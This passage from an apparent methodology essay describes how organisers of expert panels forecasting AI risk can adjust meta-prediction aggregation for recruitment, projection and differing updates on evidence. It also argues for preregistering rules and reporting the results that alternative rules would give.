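To account for how the panel was recruited, organisers can ask every member to predict each camp's forecasts separately. They would have to define the camps by something other than the forecasts themselves, such as when members expect AI to surpass people. They can then weight the predictions by each camp's share of the panel.

In the earlier example, suppose everyone predicts that 70% of concerned members and 20% of sceptics will vote yes, but the true figures are 80% and 20%. The combined prediction is 55% for the first panel, where 62% vote yes, and 35% for the second, where 38% do. "Yes" now wins on both panels. Recruitment can still decide the result if people underestimate the yes vote in one camp and overestimate it in the other. If they predict 70% and 30%, for example, "yes" wins on the first panel and "no" wins on the second.

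For probabilities, the members would predict each camp's median forecast. The XPT came close to this by having participants predict the forecasts of superforecasters and experts separately. Superforecasters had an advantage only in predicting one another. In their art studies, Prelec and colleagues asked each respondent to predict the answers of both art professionals and MIT students, but their published analysis uses only the predictions about the respondent's own group.

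A second check is to vary the order of the questions. In all seven of Prelec and colleagues' studies, respondents gave their own answers before predicting others', so their own opinions were fresh in their minds. An organiser could have a random half of the panel predict first. If predictions leaned further towards people's own views in the half that gave their own answers first, the difference would be projection, because the order of the questions gives nobody any evidence. If the two halves were the same, both might still be projecting.

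Organisers can also measure projection on questions about AI that resolve within a year or two. Suppose the panel's average forecast for an event is 40%, and a member who forecasts 60% predicts that the average will be 50%. Her prediction is halfway between the true average and her own forecast. The organisers can calculate this as soon as everyone has answered. When the events resolve, they can check whether the average forecast should have moved in the direction that pivoting suggested.

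Testing whether the surprisingly popular rule is better than a majority vote would take many questions, since even with ideal respondents, studies of 50 questions usually fail to show that it is. The results might also not apply to forecasts for 2100. In the XPT, the forecasters most concerned about AI risk held particularly extreme views only about the long term. Most of the questions from the adversarial collaboration resolve in 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much success on them should increase trust in anyone's forecast for 2100.

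In the NFT study, Chen and colleagues tried to reduce the effect of careless answers with a short quiz about cryptocurrencies. They used the results to estimate what each participant's forecast should have been, given how much she knew, and fitted their line to those estimates. Without this step, the results were similar but statistically weaker. An AI panel could use a quiz about AI, but the correction assumes that knowledge affects people's meta-predictions only through their own forecasts. Someone who knows a lot about AI has probably also read surveys of her colleagues, which would affect her meta-predictions directly.

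Organisers can ask both camps how they would respond to the same event, to find out whether they differ in their starting points or in how they weigh evidence. In an illustration from the Forecasting Research Institute, a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% would move to 3.4% if a certain event happened, which multiplies the odds by about 3.5. A concerned expert who starts at 25% and gives the event the same weight would move to 54%. If she would move only to 30%, the two disagree about what the event means, so their different starting points can't fully explain the dispute. The adversarial collaboration collected such answers and found that the most informative questions for one camp were mostly not the most informative for the other.

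Finally, organisers should choose the main rule, the cutoff and how to define the camps before they see any answers. Rutchick and colleagues published their plans for the sports and election tests beforehand, so readers could see where the team later departed from them.

The organisers should also publish the results that the other rules would have given. For the earlier panel of 100 forecasters, the results ranged from 2% to 42% depending on the rule. If a report gave only one of these figures, readers couldn't tell how much it reflected the choice of formula rather than the experts' judgments.
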